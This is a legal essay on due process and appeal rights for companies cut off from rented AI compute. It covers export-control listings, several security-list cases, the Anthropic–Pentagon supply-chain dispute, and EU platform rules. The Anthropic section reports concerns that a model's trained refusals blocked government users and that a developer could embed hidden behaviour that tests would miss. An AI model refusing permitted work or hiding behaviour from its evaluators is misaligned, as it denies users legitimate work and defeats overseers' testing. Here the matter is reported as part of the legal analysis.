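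George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. Justice Lewis Powell recounted that in March 1972, the state agency monitoring Eldridge's condition sent him a questionnaire. The agency later told him that it thought he had recovered, gave its reasons and invited him to reply in writing. It stopped his benefits after he replied. Eldridge wanted an in-person hearing before his benefits stopped, but the Supreme Court ruled against him because the decision to stop benefits depended mostly on medical records, he had already had a chance to answer in writing, and he could get a full hearing later and recover any benefits wrongly withheld.

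Alder has had much less, since nobody at BIS has told it what the problem is or asked for its side. A later hearing would not restore the weeks its engineers spent without chips. Alder's interest is commercial, so a court may give it less weight than a family's heating or a disabled man's income. BIS would also point out that the provider could probably have kept about 750 of Alder's 1,000 chips running without a license. Even so, losing a quarter of its compute mid-project could do Alder serious damage.

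The risk of a mistake is probably Alder's strongest argument. Ownership records go out of date, and the provider has a strong reason to treat doubtful customers as covered. Errors were fairly common even in utility billing. The U.S. Supreme Court cited a figure from New York, where 16% of the complaints that the state commission investigated led to an adjustment for the customer. Alder's dispute is also easy to check, because a few documents should show who bought the controlling stake and when. That supports giving Alder a chance to reply but weakens any demand for an in-person hearing.

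In 1982 Judge Richard Posner, in a case about towing parked cars, compared the *Mathews* test to a cost-benefit calculation. On that view, an extra procedure is worth having if:

reduction in the chance of error × cost of an error > cost of the procedure

Suppose a wrongful cut-off would cost Alder $2 million, and reading its documents would lower the chance of a mistake from 15% to 5%. Reading them is then worth 0.10 × $2 million, or $200,000, and an official could probably do it in a day. These figures are invented, and judges rarely put numbers on the test. The danger of leaving the chips running in the meantime also counts against the reading, and nobody can measure that danger well.

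BIS has shown that it can tolerate some delay, since it gave providers 90 days to get licenses for existing customers. Alder could send its documents and get an answer within that time. The Supreme Court made a similar point about the Memphis utility, which left at least 30 days between sending a bill and cutting off service.

A court that balanced all this would probably require a written notice that Alder's ownership was the problem, a copy of the records BIS was relying on, and a week or two to reply. Someone at BIS with authority to decide that the rule did not cover Alder would then have to read the reply before the deadline.

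### What a damaged reputation adds

A company without a property interest can sometimes argue, as the payday lenders did, that the government deprived it of liberty by damaging its reputation. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, the company must also have lost a legal right or been largely shut out of its trade by the stigma.

The doctrine comes from *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971). A police chief had notices put up in every liquor store in a town forbidding sales to a woman he considered an excessive drinker. Because the notices shamed her and made it illegal to sell her alcohol, the Supreme Court held that she should have been notified and given a hearing before they went up.

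Two Chinese companies recently got opposite results under this doctrine. Both were on a list of "Chinese military companies" that the Pentagon has to publish each year. Companies on the list cannot get certain government contracts, grants and loans. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, relied on those exclusions. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that the exclusions and the damage to Hesai's name were together enough. Hesai did not have to name a contract it wanted.

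Four days earlier, in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the court rejected a claim by the drone maker DJI, which had argued only that the listing shut it out of its trade. DJI had lost some large customers, but by its own account it still led the market. It could have relied on the lost contracts, as Hesai did, but its lawyers had not made that argument on appeal.

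Unlike most companies that complain about a damaged name, Alder has lost a legal right but has not been publicly criticized. A provider can't supply it with large amounts of compute without a license, much as the liquor stores could not serve Constantineau. The Supreme Court held in *Bishop v. Wood* (1976) that reasons given to a dismissed policeman in private did not harm his reputation in the constitutional sense. A quiet cut-off may therefore give Alder a weaker stigma-plus claim than a public accusation would, so it should rely mainly on a property claim.

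### What companies on security lists have won

The D.C. Circuit set out the basic procedure for security listings in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001). The State Department had put the council (an Iranian opposition group) and an allied organization on its terrorist list without warning them. The court held that the department should have told them about the planned listing, shown them the unclassified evidence and let them reply in writing before it decided.

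The same court applied those requirements to a business deal in *Ralls v CFIUS* (Henderson, 2014). Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four Oregon wind farm projects near a US Navy site. CFIUS, a committee of federal officials that reviews foreign investments, restricted Ralls's access to the sites, and President Obama then ordered the company to sell the projects. Wakeman (2014) noted in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* that no federal court had previously considered what due process requires in these reviews.

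*Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. v. US Department of Treasury*, a Ninth Circuit case, concerned an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury froze in February 2004 on suspicion of supporting terrorists. The Treasury gave no reasons for seven months, though it asked the charity for a copy of the Koran. The charity correctly guessed that the inquiry might concern a $150,000 check to Chechnya, but mistakenly thought it might also concern its distribution of Korans.

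| Case | What the government withheld | What the court required | What the claimant gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *National Council of Resistance of Iran* (2001) | Advance notice and the unclassified evidence | Both, and a chance to reply before a final decision | A new decision, but the listing stayed in force meanwhile |
| *Ralls* (2014) | The unclassified evidence behind the order to sell | Access to that evidence and a chance to rebut it | A further review, then a settlement in 2015 |
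| *Al Haramain* (2011, amended 2012) | Most of its reasons for four years, and any summary of the classified evidence | Prompt reasons, and a way to soften the use of secret evidence | Rulings that the Treasury had acted unconstitutionally, but no removal from the list |
| *Hesai* (2026) | The unclassified evidence, until after the decision | The same steps as in 2001 | A new decision, but the 2024 listing stayed in force meanwhile |

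Winning on procedure seldom gets anyone off a list quickly. The council's ally, the People's Mojahedin, won again in 2010 because the State Department still hadn't let it answer the unclassified evidence. The group left the terrorist list only in 2012, after the court gave the department a deadline. The Pentagon withdrew Hesai's first listing in October 2024 while the company was suing, then immediately relisted the company on partly new grounds. The Pentagon listed Hesai again in June 2026, two months before the company won its appeal.

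WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug services company, has done better, at least for now. On 7 August 2026, it persuaded a Washington judge to stop the Pentagon from giving any effect to its listing during the lawsuit, according to the Chinese news report *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展* (Xiao, 2026). The Pentagon's list then had 188 companies.

Courts also disagree about whether a company must show that a hearing would have changed the result. The Ninth Circuit left Al Haramain on the list because it thought better procedures would have made no difference, according to the court's summary, which Lawfare reprinted. The Charity & Security Network reported that the government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

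The Pentagon likewise argued that Hesai had not said what new evidence it would have offered. Garcia replied that the company had also lost the chance to answer the Pentagon's evidence, and the court could not assume its answer would have failed. Garcia's approach seems better, since a company can hardly draft a reply to evidence it hasn't seen. Alder might succeed under either approach, because it can use the sale documents to show exactly what BIS would have learned.

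A new decision would also be worth more to Alder than it was to Hesai. The Pentagon and Hesai disagree about how to interpret a large business's links to the Chinese state, and the same officials may well reach the same conclusion after reading Hesai's reply. Alder's dispute is a simple factual one that a single contract might settle. Alder is also an American company, like the plaintiff in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which came nine days after *Hesai*.

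### When can the hearing wait?

The government can act before giving notice if a warning would defeat the action's purpose. The Supreme Court once let officials seize a yacht without notice because the owner could have sailed it away. Similarly, courts let the Treasury freeze a suspected terrorist group's bank accounts without warning because the group could move the money within hours.

But officials need a specific reason to think a warning would do harm. The Pentagon said companies might spin off assets or hide their ownership if they knew a listing was coming. Garcia was not convinced, because Hesai's shares trade publicly and the company already knew the Pentagon wanted it on the list.

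BIS could make this argument more strongly. Its rule depends on ownership, and a Shenzhen group that learned of a coming cut-off might transfer its shares to a friendly buyer. BIS would want to know whether Alder was sold before the rule, who bought it and whether the old parent still has any influence over it. BIS therefore has good reason to examine the sale closely, and to do that it needs to hear from Alder.

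Some compute cases are urgent. If an AI agent on rented chips is breaking into hospital networks, nobody should wait to hear from the customer before stopping it. The government would then have to give the customer an explanation and a chance to reply soon after. Al Haramain did not argue that the Treasury should have warned it before freezing its assets, but it still won its due process claim because the Treasury took so long to explain the freeze.

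### Secret evidence

BIS may know about a company's owners from an intercepted message or an informant. Courts let agencies rely on classified evidence that the company never sees, and a judge can read it privately. But a false report that the Shenzhen group still appoints Alder's directors could go uncorrected for years if Alder never hears of it.

The Ninth Circuit said in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. v. US Department of Treasury* that the government should reduce this unfairness where it safely can. It might give the company an unclassified summary, or let a lawyer with a security clearance read the evidence. The Treasury said this would be too much work with so many people on its list. The court was skeptical, partly because the Treasury had managed a three-page summary in another case. But the court accepted that neither method may be possible when even the subject of the evidence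 is secret, as it sometimes is.

DJI won a narrower point about secrecy. The Pentagon had blacked out everything but the heading in its explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defense industry. The trial judge still upheld the finding that DJI had contributed, relying on other unclassified material and the government lawyers' arguments. Garcia sent the case back because a court may not supply its own reasons for an agency's decision. The trial judge can now read the secret version and decide whether DJI or its lawyers may see any of it.

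Much of the evidence about a compute customer's ownership will probably come from company registers and commercial databases. BIS would have little justification for withholding that material from Alder.

### Procedures for companies that BIS names

The best-known export control list is the Entity List, which names foreign companies, universities and other organizations that the Bureau of Industry and Security considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers generally need a license to send a listed organization goods, software or technology that US export rules cover. The listing does not in itself forbid providers from renting computing time to the organization, but a cautious provider may refuse.

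A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It can add a company by majority vote if specific facts give it "reasonable cause to believe" that the company is involved in harmful activities or is likely to be. BIS then publishes the company's name and a short explanation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, normally without warning the company first.

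The company can then write to the committee's chair and ask for removal or a change to its entry, giving reasons and evidence. The regulations provide for a vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the request, unless the members agree to postpone it. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list. BIS sends the result in writing, and the company cannot challenge it through BIS's ordinary appeal procedure. These procedures do not guarantee that the company will see the evidence against it, so it may have to answer charges it can only guess at.

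A temporary denial order is an emergency measure against a company that BIS thinks is about to break export rules. It generally bars the company from dealing in anything the rules cover and bars others from helping it do so. A senior BIS official can issue one without hearing from the company, usually for up to 180 days, and can renew it. The company may oppose a renewal in writing.

The company can also appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes involving federal agencies. It has to argue that the evidence does not show the order is needed to prevent an imminent violation. The judge has ten working days to make a recommendation, and the Under Secretary who runs BIS then has five to make the final decision. The order stays in force during the appeal. This three-week process is fast by legal standards, and BIS could probably run a similar one for disputed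 ownership.

An American provider facing a civil fine for breaking export rules has even stronger protection, because BIS must offer it a formal hearing before imposing the fine. Alder could lose far more money from a cut-off than the provider would from a modest fine, without getting any hearing.

### Suing over export controls

The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's export control work from most of the APA, including the sections that allow people to sue. A company on the Entity List therefore cannot use the APA to argue that BIS had too little evidence or explained its decision badly. DJI's successful argument about the blacked-out reasons would probably not be available either.

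In 2020, BIS listed the Xinjiang subsidiary of Esquel, a Hong Kong clothing company, over alleged forced labor. Esquel ran into this limit when it argued that BIS had exceeded its powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit reviewed that argument outside the APA, considering only whether BIS had violated a clear statutory limit, and refused to suspend the listing.

Constitutional claims may proceed even when APA claims cannot. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a CIA employee said that the agency had dismissed him because he was gay. The Supreme Court held that he could not challenge the dismissal itself under the APA but could bring constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. *Ralls* helps Alder even more. A ban on reviewing the president's decision did not stop Ralls from challenging the procedure behind it, according to *Appeals Court Finds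 Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

The export control statute is less sweeping, because it exempts BIS from parts of the APA and does not mention constitutional claims. A company like Alder should therefore be able to argue that BIS owed it notice and a chance to reply, but it could not use that argument to have a judge decide whether its chips threatened national security. No appeals court appears to have decided whether the procedure in *Hesai* also applies to the Entity List.

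### Foreign customers

Most companies that the November rule covers are foreign, and many have no due process rights under American law. The D.C. Circuit has held that a foreign organization with no property or presence in the United States cannot claim constitutional protection. The Iranian council could sue because it had an office in Washington and claimed an interest in an American bank account. Two Irish republican groups failed to meet this test in 2002, although some of their American members had rented post office boxes and used a bank account on the groups' behalf.

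The Dublin software company with a Shenzhen parent would probably lose too if it had no American office and rented all its chips in Malaysia. Its contract with an American provider might not count as property in the United States. A court could decide differently if the company kept its models on servers in Virginia, but nobody knows how much weight that connection would carry. The company would have a stronger claim if it set up an American subsidiary, at least for the subsidiary's own losses.

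Alder can rely on the Constitution even though its chips are in Malaysia, because it is a California company. It could do so even if it still had a Chinese parent, since Ralls did so while under Chinese ownership.

This distinction is hard to defend as a way to prevent mistakes, because BIS can be wrong about an Irish company as easily as a Californian one. The usual justification is that the US Constitution protects the American community and people with real connections to it, and that foreign companies can ask their own governments for help. BIS could still give foreign customers a chance to correct a mistake, since no court ruling prevents it from offering more than the Constitution requires.

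### Customers that nobody has listed

A listed company at least knows that the government made a decision and where to object. A customer dropped on a provider's own suspicion has no listing to contest. Suppose a provider closes the account of a second American company because it is worried that a Chinese investor owns 20% of the company's shares. BIS has never considered the company, so there is no listing for the Entity List committee to remove and no denial order to appeal.

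Companies on a list can therefore have more procedural rights than companies the government has never accused of anything. A mistaken listing does much more harm than one provider's refusal, which is a good reason to give listed companies more protection. But if other providers refuse the same customer, the effect could be close to that of a listing.

BIS can also act against a customer without listing it. The export regulations let BIS tell a supplier privately, by letter, that sales to that customer need a license. If BIS sent Alder's provider such a letter, Alder would have a government decision to challenge and much better evidence that BIS was responsible, but Alder might never see the letter.

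BIS has not yet made any decision about Alder. Anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS administrative action can use its general appeal procedure, so Alder could try to appeal if BIS refused the provider's license. BIS might respond that only the provider can appeal. While the application is pending, there is no refusal to appeal, and the procedure does not cover challenges to the November rule itself.

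Alder could ask BIS in writing for its view on whether the rule applies. A favorable answer might persuade the provider to turn the chips back on. The company with the 20% investor could do the same, but the provider could still close its account even if BIS replied that the rule does not cover the company, because the rule does not require providers to keep customers. Birch Lab and Cedar Bio would gain even less from asking, since no export rule restricts either of them.

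## When government tells contractors to stop dealing with an AI company

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told every company that did business with the military to stop doing business with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The government excluded Anthropic as a supplier of models but did not deny it compute, and no cloud provider is known to have cut it off. But the order worked through private companies, much as BIS's November rule does, so the two lawsuits over it help show where public law limits such orders.

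### From the meeting to the ban

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both had been in its terms for military users from the start, according to the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

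On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

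The next afternoon President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company. He added that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment afterwards, on 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March, with 30 days to appeal to the Pentagon. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael also emailed Amodei about new contract language, saying he thought they were "very close".

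Within weeks, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. Several law firms suggested that military contractors reconsider their dealings with the company. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that it would lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the ban stood.

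### The security argument and the reply

The government's argument starts from how companies make AI models. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the Pentagon cannot fully predict what a model will refuse by inspecting it. Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. The Pentagon feared that a company with strong views about war might build those views into a future model in a way that tests would miss.

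The government argued that canceling Anthropic's own contracts would not have removed this risk, because Claude could still reach military systems through subcontractors. Another argument for its position is democratic, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no say over an AI company's terms of service. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the government's side, criticized the August decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential AI supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

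Anthropic replied that its two restrictions existed only in the contract. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it could not change or shut off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested every new version before approving it. Courthouse News reported that at a hearing in May, the company's lawyer said the Pentagon had milder ways to deal with doubts about future models than a blacklisting power it had never used.

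The government's own behavior also weakened its case by making a real fear of sabotage harder to believe. It had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security days before declaring it a threat. By April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work. These facts don't rule out such a fear, since a government can want a product and still distrust its maker.

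The worry about future models is the strongest part of the security argument, since nobody can yet inspect a large model and be sure how it will behave. But that worry applies to every AI developer, and the government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of this kind. The remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges at the May hearing suggested that lost trust and the unpredictability of AI might be enough to justify the label.

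### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Its challenge under the older statute, Section 3252, went to Judge Rita Lin in Northern California. Challenges under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and issued her full ruling in August. The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) by 2–1, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing the majority opinion.

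| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Section 3252, from 2010 | Supply Chain Security Act, from 2018 |
| Meaning of supply chain risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Actions reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's posts, and the Section 3252 designation | The exclusion of Claude under the 2018 act |
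| Did Anthropic pose such a risk? | No | Yes |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | A contract dispute, not retaliation |
| Due process | The government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Unlawful | Not under review |
| Outcome | Anthropic wins orders against the designation and both directives | The exclusion stands |

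Lin called the ban on contractors a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on a company through the businesses that deal with it. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of certain sensitive computer systems, but not decide whom its contractors deal with in the rest of their business. The government conceded that no statute authorized the contractor ban in Hegseth's post.

The designation had other faults. Section 3252 requires the Pentagon to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but Hegseth's letters to congressional committees contained no such explanation. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the intelligence under secretary, but Michael did it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company. Lin also ruled against eight other agencies that had ordered an end to their use of Claude after Trump's post, but she rejected a separate claim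 that Trump had exceeded his powers.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's decision because she disagreed with the majority's reading of the 2018 act. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) gives a useful account of the disagreement, though CCIA is a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case. The majority held that to "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it skillfully, and that to "deny" a function can mean declining to allow it, so a supplier's motive did not matter. Henderson thought Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority's reading makes a supplier a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

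The majority's textual argument is reasonable, since Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in its list of harmful acts. But Henderson's objection is serious. Most software comes with terms that limit its use, and few people would call a supplier that openly states those terms a saboteur.

### Why the results differ

The statutes explain part of the difference. The 2018 act covers "any person", so it is easier to apply to an American company with no hostile intent than a statute about an "adversary", but Henderson read the 2018 act as requiring bad intent too. Only Lin reviewed the ban on contractors' other business, so the D.C. Circuit's decision does not approve it.

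The 2018 act normally requires an agency to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but the agency can delay both for an urgent national security reason. Section 3252 gives the supplier no procedural protections. Lin thought Congress probably left them out because it had foreign enemies in mind, who usually lack due process rights. She held that following the statute was not enough to satisfy due process when the target was an American company.

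The judges disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas pointed out, in a passage that Reason published, that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without suffering for it. Amodei had published a long essay about AI weapons in January, and the Pentagon kept negotiating, acting only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post and concluded that the dispute was mainly contractual.

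Lin considered the same timeline and instead emphasized that the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for years, had praised Claude, and had not mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael's assessment then gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same without that speech, which the government could not do.

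The two courts were partly considering different speech. Katsas asked whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for supporting AI regulation, while Lin focused on the company's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations. The timing alone cannot show whether the Pentagon was punishing speech, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract and criticized the Pentagon publicly. Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic is better evidence that it was. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but it hardly explains why a company that makes military boots should not use Claude for its payroll.

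The judges also disagreed about urgency. The United States was at war with Iran, and in April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's choice of technology during a war. In September the majority held that Anthropic had promptly received notice and reasons, and then had a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

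Lin found no urgency. The Pentagon had given Anthropic three days to decide, planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and was still negotiating after it announced the ban. The government could reply that an army at war cannot replace its software immediately, so a gradual withdrawal does not prove there was no danger. But Lin's view seems more convincing, because giving Anthropic a few days to respond would have made little difference to a six-month withdrawal. Her view also fits better with *Hesai*, a decision insisting on advance notice that the D.C. Circuit issued only five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic.

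### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that, in its petition, the company accused the majority of giving the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The company also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicted with Lin's.

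Outside commentators have also criticized the decision. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faulted the majority for relying on a dictionary when the act's legislative history pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet whether to rehear the case.

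In California, the government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August ruling. It would normally have 60 days from the final judgment to do so.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for those systems. Lin's ruling protects contractors' other dealings with Anthropic but does not require the Pentagon to buy anything from the company.

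### What carries over to compute

Courts can review an agency's action under the APA only if it is final, which means that the agency has finished deciding and that legal consequences follow. The government argued that Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the AI company was not final because he had no authority to impose it and so could not have meant what he wrote. Lin replied that this argument would let agencies escape review by exceeding their powers. Hegseth, the head of the department, had issued the order himself and demanded immediate compliance. The Pentagon could also enforce it quietly by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it.

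If the Secretary of Commerce posted that no data center may serve Birch Lab, the nonprofit in case B, a court could review the post under Lin's reasoning even though no formal document followed it. Providers that need export licenses would have as much reason to obey as military contractors did. Commerce would probably reply that Congress has exempted its export control work from most of the APA. Birch could answer that the post was not export control work because no export rule restricts Birch. Birch could also bring constitutional claims in any case.

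The phone call about Birch would probably not count as final, because the official ordered nothing and may have had no power to speak for the department.

The Anthropic cases also show how far an order's effects can extend beyond its legal limits. In the California case, the Justice Department described the designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had described his ban. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports the department's assurances that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general license to help write software for a military system. But Hegseth did not withdraw his post, and the government's lawyer would not agree to a court order blocking it.

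A contractor that had read only the post had good reason to drop Anthropic entirely. Read literally, the post would even have cut off Anthropic's compute, because Amazon and Google both rent it chips and sell cloud services to the military. Alder Robotics, the company in case A, faces a smaller version of this problem. Unless BIS publicly confirms that it may, Alder's provider may be too nervous to keep renting it even the 750 or so chips that probably need no license.

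The California case also involved a mistake that a hearing could have corrected. Michael's assessment, the only analysis behind the designation, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic had no way to do either, and could have said so in a letter. Michael repeated the warning to the court on 17 March, after Anthropic had sued, but dropped it from his next statement a week later. The government later said that real-time access to Claude was not its true concern.

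Correcting a mistake does not always change the result. The Pentagon reconsidered Anthropic's exclusion under the 2018 act but kept it in place, and the company received the decision in early June. Once officials say they do not trust a company, no single document will change their minds. Alder would probably gain more from reconsideration, because its dispute is only about who owns the company.

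Alder would have more trouble getting a court to lift the restriction in the meantime. Lin set the designation aside because the Pentagon had misapplied the statute and denied Anthropic a hearing. Alder cannot bring that kind of APA claim against BIS. Even if it won on due process, it might have to go without its chips while it waited for a new decision, as Hesai stayed on the Pentagon's list after winning.

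The D.C. Circuit's decision could affect cloud companies, which also limit how customers may use their services. Microsoft, for example, has enforced its mass-surveillance ban against Israel's Ministry of Defense. If it enforced the same terms against the Pentagon, the majority's reading might let the Pentagon call Microsoft a supply chain risk. That would give the government another way to pressure the companies it relies on to police compute.

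### What does not carry over

In both cases the government was partly acting as a customer. Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, and Katsas deferred to the Pentagon's judgment about its own systems. BIS is restricting what two private companies may do with each other, and it is not buying anything from Alder. Such a restriction normally requires clearer legal authority than a decision not to buy. Neither supply chain statute lets the government tell a data center which customers to serve.

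Anthropic's due process claim also depended on losses that Alder has not suffered. Officials had publicly called Anthropic a danger to the country and taken away its right to compete for government work. Alder lost its chips quietly and may never have wanted a government contract. Cedar Bio, the startup in case C, cannot use either ruling because no official told its provider to do anything.

Anthropic also had unusually good evidence, because the president and the secretary had announced the ban themselves. Hegseth's posts and Michael's assessment gave Lin direct evidence of motive, but the D.C. Circuit still found no retaliation. Birch would probably have a harder time proving retaliation with, at best, some notes of a phone call.

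## Reasons and appeals for customers who are cut off

To challenge a cut-off under the Constitution, a customer must first show that the government was responsible for it. Legislators can remove that obstacle by requiring providers to give customers reasons and an appeal, whoever was behind the decision.

American law already does something similar in lending. A lender that refuses a loan has to give the applicant specific reasons, at least on request. If it relied on a consumer's credit report, it also has to name the agency that supplied the report. The consumer can dispute a mistake, and the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. Alder Robotics lost its chips in case A because of an ownership record that it says is out of date, but no equivalent law lets it see the record or makes anyone check it.

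### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) mainly governs how internet companies deal with illegal and unwanted content, but it also gives users rights when a company acts against them.

Article 17 requires a hosting company to send a user a written statement of reasons when it removes their content, suspends the service or closes their account because of information they provided. In the statement, the company must explain what it restricted, on what facts and under which rule, and how the user can challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether software flagged the content or made the decision, and whether someone else's complaint prompted it. The user must receive the statement by the time the restriction starts.

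Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the company, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the process, so the company cannot leave complaints entirely to software. If a complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the company must reverse it promptly.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The user pays little or nothing, and the company normally covers the cost. The body should decide within 90 days, or 180 if the case is very complex. The company must engage in good faith, but the body cannot force it to comply with its decision. Users can still go to court.

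### Do these duties cover rented chips?

Under the *Digital Services Act*, a hosting company stores information at a customer's request, and an online platform is a hosting company that also spreads that information to the public. Article 17 binds all hosting companies, but Articles 20 and 21 bind only online platforms, excluding small ones. According to the preamble, cloud computing is a kind of hosting, but a cloud company does not become an online platform merely by supplying the infrastructure for somebody else's website.

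Suppose a lab in Lyon publishes an AI model on a public model-sharing site, and the site deletes the model for breaking the site's rules. The lab should get reasons, an internal complaint process and access to a dispute body. If a cloud company stops the same lab from training its next model, the lab has no right to either kind of appeal and may not get reasons.

Renting out chips is mostly a processing service, not storage. But customers nearly always keep data and models on the provider's machines, so the provider probably counts as a hosting company for at least part of what it does. The bigger difficulty is that Article 17 applies only when the provider considers the customer's information illegal or contrary to its terms. It clearly applies if the provider finds stolen medical records in the training data, but it does not apply if the provider objects to the customer's owner or an unpaid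 bill.

A ban on a type of training falls somewhere in between. The provider could say that it objects to what the lab is doing, not to any information. The lab could reply that it uploaded the training code and data and the provider has forbidden it to use them. The lab's argument is stronger if the provider examined those files than if it only noticed an unusual pattern of chip use. No court appears to have decided the point.

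The DSA therefore does little for customers that lose compute under an export rule. The Dublin software company with a Shenzhen parent could not demand a statement of reasons under Article 17, because that article covers restrictions based on information the customer provided, and its provider is objecting to its ownership. The DSA does not protect Alder, Birch Lab and Cedar Bio because they are outside the EU.

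Another European law, the Data Act, does cover cloud computing. It gives customers that switch providers at least 30 days to retrieve their data. But it was written for customers that want to leave, and it gives customers cut off by their provider no right to reasons or an appeal.

### The rules for business users

Regulation 2019/1150, the platform-to-business (P2B) Regulation, protects businesses that sell to consumers through app stores, online marketplaces and similar services. Article 4 requires a platform to give reasons when it restricts or suspends a business. The platform must also give 30 days' notice before ending the service altogether, unless the law requires it to act sooner or the business has repeatedly broken the terms. If the platform reverses its decision, it must reinstate the business and restore the business's access to its data without undue delay. Article 11 requires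 all but small platforms to run a free complaints system.

The regulation does not cover chip rental, because a compute provider sells its own service and does not connect its customers to consumers. But Article 4 would be a better model for compute than the DSA, because its duty to give reasons applies whatever the platform's objection is. A version for compute providers would cover a company dropped over its ownership.

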